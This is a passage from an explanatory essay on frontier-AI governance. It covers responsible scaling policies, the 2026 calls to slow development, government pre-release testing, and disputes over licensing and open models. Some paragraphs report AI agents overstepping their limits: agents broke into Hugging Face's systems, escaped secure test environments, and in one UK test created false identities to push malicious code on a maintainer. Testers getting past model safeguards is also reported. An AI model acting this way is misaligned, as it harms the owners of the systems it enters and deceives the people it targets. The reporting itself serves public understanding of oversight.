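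Critics replied that this reversed the normal treatment of hazardous technology. In most industries, they argued, a company must show that its product is safe, whereas an RSP allows work to continue until testing reveals a danger. They also complained that the companies always placed the slowdown far in the future, although many of the companies' own employees expected extremely powerful AI within five years. They warned that a stop would come too late if somebody had already stolen or leaked a dangerous model. Defenders answered that less careful developers would use any immediate pause to catch up.

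The value of a conditional stop depends largely on how good the tests are. If they reliably reveal a dangerous ability while it is still weak, a conditional stop gives most of the protection of a pause with much less disruption. If they miss dangerous abilities, the developer continues with more confidence than it should have. Strict enough standards would make the two policies almost identical. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said before the summit that agreeing on safety standards would "naturally cause the pause", because the next models could not meet them. At Bletchley Park, Amodei described RSPs as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

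### How the commitments fared

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but could no longer rule it out. Applying the safeguards was a cautious reading of the policy, and Anthropic could release the model because they were ready. However, they fell short of the standard in Amodei's speech, because Anthropic aimed to make dangerous information very hard to extract and to respond quickly when somebody succeeded, rather than to guarantee that the model would never provide it.

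In 2026 Anthropic loosened the pledge. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised the original version as saying that if the company's tools outgrew its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Amodei (2026) said something similar in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But it is much harder for an outsider to check a condition based on what the company's leaders believe than one based on a test result.

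OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development that year after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". In late September, Fortune reported that the company had paused training a second time after agents again escaped a secure test environment. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

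All three of OpenAI's halts were closer to conditional stops because they responded to specific failures, although the company described the first two as pauses. They show that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay. In the first two cases, however, the warning came after agents had already escaped, and a good test is supposed to provide a warning before that happens.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

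By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted more than conditional stops. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that urged the US government to support an international means of slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei signed it. Altman said in late July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

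On 12 September Amodei published his own proposal, for "pacing" rather than a pause. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal destructively. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet.

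The proposal also addressed his objection to the 2023 letter. Models were now an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research, he wrote, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic immediately to the first step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. The other steps needed cooperation, first between companies in democratic countries and then between governments, including authoritarian ones.

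Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, backed the call the same day. Hassabis also responded favourably. Suleyman had told Bloomberg (2025) the previous December that he saw no sign of models improving themselves or operating autonomously, and expected such capabilities in five or perhaps ten years, which was close to his 2023 estimate. Two days after Amodei's essay, however, he said "now's the time" for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that he thought this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models were.

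The proposal revived the suspicion of self-interest that LeCun had raised in 2023. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company can benefit from a general slowdown because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. This is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

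Within a week, on 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the executives' public replies to Amodei and the employees' statement from July.

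The plaintiffs object to private coordination between competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. On this view, one company may lawfully make a conditional stop, but companies need government approval to slow down together. Yet the July statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, so its signatories thought companies would struggle to slow down alone.

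Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman thought companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies one.

Even so, in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful systems first. The campaign group PauseAI has tried to meet that objection by calling for an international agreement, not for any country to stop alone. The agreement would halt development of only the most powerful systems, until there is a clear consensus that developers can build them safely. Amodei also wants governments to coordinate, but to limit the speed of development rather than halt it.

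## Regulation and government testing: what was proposed, agreed and carried out

A company's safety policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it. Governments can add outside control to different degrees. Under *voluntary testing*, a company chooses whether to show a model to government experts, who can warn of dangers but cannot stop the release. Under *mandatory testing*, the company must submit the model, and the law may also let the government block it. Under *licensing*, the company needs government permission to build or release certain models, so a model stays off the market if officials never reach a decision, whereas under either form of testing the company could release it.

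### What the four proposed in 2023

In May 2023, six months before the summit, Altman called for a new agency to license AI work above a certain threshold of capability. He told a US Senate subcommittee that the agency should be able to withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. Because licensing would apply only above the threshold, he could still tell business leaders in November that existing tools did not need heavy regulation. But a model's abilities are hard to predict, so a company might not discover that it needed a licence until it had built the model.

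Suleyman also argued for licensing in 2023, and wanted governments to start with "the big guys". Few companies could afford the largest training runs, so regulators would have few to watch. But he saw a "conundrum" in open source, because a licensed company can cut off a dangerous customer but can no longer do so once it has published the model.

Hassabis told The Guardian that the world needed to start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research for governments. An international centre for safety research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, could follow, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI systems. Only this last body would check on developers, and the atomic agency's own inspectors cannot shut down a reactor. That October, Suleyman joined a group that proposed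 a scientific panel similar to the one Hassabis wanted.

Governments at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, which Bengio would lead with advisers from the participating countries. It became the International AI Safety Report, and a new edition came out in 2026.

Amodei proposed that companies try out and improve policies like Anthropic's RSP, and that governments then turn the best parts into a system of testing and auditing with outside oversight. He did not want legislators to copy the RSP itself, which he called a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. His approach would let regulators learn from practice before they wrote rules into law. It also left companies to decide what to try, and he set no date for legislation. His speech did not address whether a government should be able to block a release.

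Participants in the roundtable on responsible scaling took a similar view. According to the UK government summary, company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. Licensing was on the agenda for the roundtable on national policy but does not appear in the published summary of that discussion.

### The testing statement of 2 November

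The next day, Sunak's smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, reached an agreement that contained no regulation. In the statement published by the UK government, the participants gave developers responsibility for testing their own models and finding ways to reduce the risks. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluated frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", share results where it was safe, and work towards common standards.

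The summit neither obliged companies to hand over models nor gave governments the power to block them. The participants did not specify which models they meant or set a deadline for companies. The nearest thing to a deadline was the UK institute's own aim to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

The statement also gave each government a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading developers were American, so this wording gave Britain little claim to test their models first. The statement preserved the responsibilities of countries where companies deploy the models, but did not give those countries a right of access.

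Official descriptions of the agreement went further than the statement itself. In the chair's summary, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release, whereas the statement refers to "external evaluations", which a private organisation could carry out. The summary also welcomed companies' commitments to allow pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The companies may therefore have promised more in discussion than they put into the statement.

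In remarks published by the UK government, Sunak said that until then only the companies had tested their models, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". This was slightly unfair, since outside researchers had tested GPT-4 at OpenAI's invitation before its release. The conflict of interest was real, but under the new agreement a company could still choose which models the testers saw and whether to act on the results.

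Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* described the agreement as one among 27 governments, apparently confusing it with the Declaration. The article correctly called the agreement non-binding and noted that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when.

Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another idea was to presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, which would create "gates" before deployment. Some wanted governments to begin testing early in a model's training. The summit left these proposals to later meetings in South Korea and France. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further voluntary commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK and the United States declined to sign the final declaration.

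### The UK institute's access to models

In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the UK institute some early access, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet let it test models before release. That June, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its findings with its new American counterpart.

The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version before Anthropic released it in October. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the safeguards meant to stop it from giving dangerous answers. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic could use such findings to improve its defences, but neither government had a say in whether the company released the model.

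The American institute had by then signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or require the government to publish its tests. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses the institute, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after joint British and American testing.

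By 2026 the UK institute also had agreements with Google DeepMind and with Microsoft, where Suleyman now works, according to CEPA, a Washington research group. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests.

In July 2026 the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on AI agents and recorded 19 unauthorised actions across ten of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm. The testers had given the agents internet access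 and switched off the companies' cybersecurity filters to measure their full abilities, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. But they do show that a law on testing would have to specify whether it covered only a model or also an agent with tools and access to outside systems.

In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving the UK institute access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

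Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold their newest models from Britain until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official said "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Politico, as cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Another government's request could therefore interrupt the cooperation Britain had sought by inviting the companies to Bletchley.

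Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that, as of November 2026, the institute still had no legal power to make companies share models. Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models when it took office in 2024, but has not introduced them. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in July while refusing to rule out legislation. Britain could require testing before a model is released in the UK, but an American company might then delay its British release and could still launch elsewhere.

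### The American framework and the dispute over licensing

The United States went further towards controlling releases in 2026 without passing a new law. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the government's pre-release testing programme, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

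On 2 June President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

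The order was narrower than the Bletchley statement, which also covered risks to safety and society. The order's threshold is based on capability, like Altman's in 2023, but it does not let any agency refuse permission. Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary review could miss dangers if major developers did not take part or officials had too little time.

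Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions within three weeks. By then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, ITPro reported. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the reversal as part of a volatile approach.

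While those controls were in force, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as possible. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

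The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has watched the government punish a competitor cannot freely refuse a request. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It objects to secret rules that a president could use to favour one company over another, and wants Congress to add disclosure and a right to go to court.

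Other analysts emphasised how little the order itself required. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found little appetite in the order for regulating the industry. Lawyers writing for Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to impose licensing unless an existing or new law authorised it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. Both points concern the order's text, but the argument for de facto licensing rests mostly on what officials did afterwards. The Commerce Department avoided the legal obstacle by using its separate powers over exports.

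OpenAI did wait for permission before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, so the description is fair for that model. But no published rule required it to wait or explained what it had to prove, as a normal licensing law would. The administration completed its voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. Two months later, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments, according to Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent support for the licensing argument.

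### How the four positions changed

Altman moved away from the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and argued that the federal government should set such rules. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 a year later, it said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company. OpenAI was objecting to officials controlling who could use a model, which does not show that Altman opposes mandatory testing but is hard to reconcile with his 2023 proposal.

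Amodei, by contrast, moved towards binding regulation. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules modelled on those for aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. If the testers found unacceptable risks, the government could block the release. This power would cover only those four dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

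This is mandatory testing with a power to block, which Amodei's Bletchley speech had not included. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed useless work while missing the worst dangers. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for this reason, and in 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required companies only to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

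Amodei had learned the same lesson from Anthropic's own policy. He wrote that under a rigid list of requirements, those that mattered very little could easily take up 95% of the company's compliance work. The policy was therefore useful as a prototype partly because it showed what legislators should avoid. He changed his mind about binding rules chiefly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities convinced him that the risks had arrived. His proposal still depends on a government that uses its power fairly, and Anthropic's experience with export controls that same month shows why he wanted limits on that power.

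In February 2025 Hassabis again proposed an international research centre like CERN and a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and added a third organisation in which many countries would decide how to use advanced AI. In September 2026 Suleyman called for leading laboratories to tell third parties how capable their models are. This would require less of companies than the licensing he favoured in 2023, because outsiders could see a danger but would have no means of stopping a release.

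### Open models

None of these changes resolved Suleyman's conundrum. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances noted that openness helps research and transparency, but that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, whose developers can add safeguards later or shut off access. Amodei wants governments to be able to block an unsafe release or reverse it, but a reversal would do little once people had downloaded an open model.

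Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a system built on voluntary cooperation was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. An American licensing law would face a similar limit, because it could stop companies in the United States, but not Chinese developers, from publishing a dangerous model.
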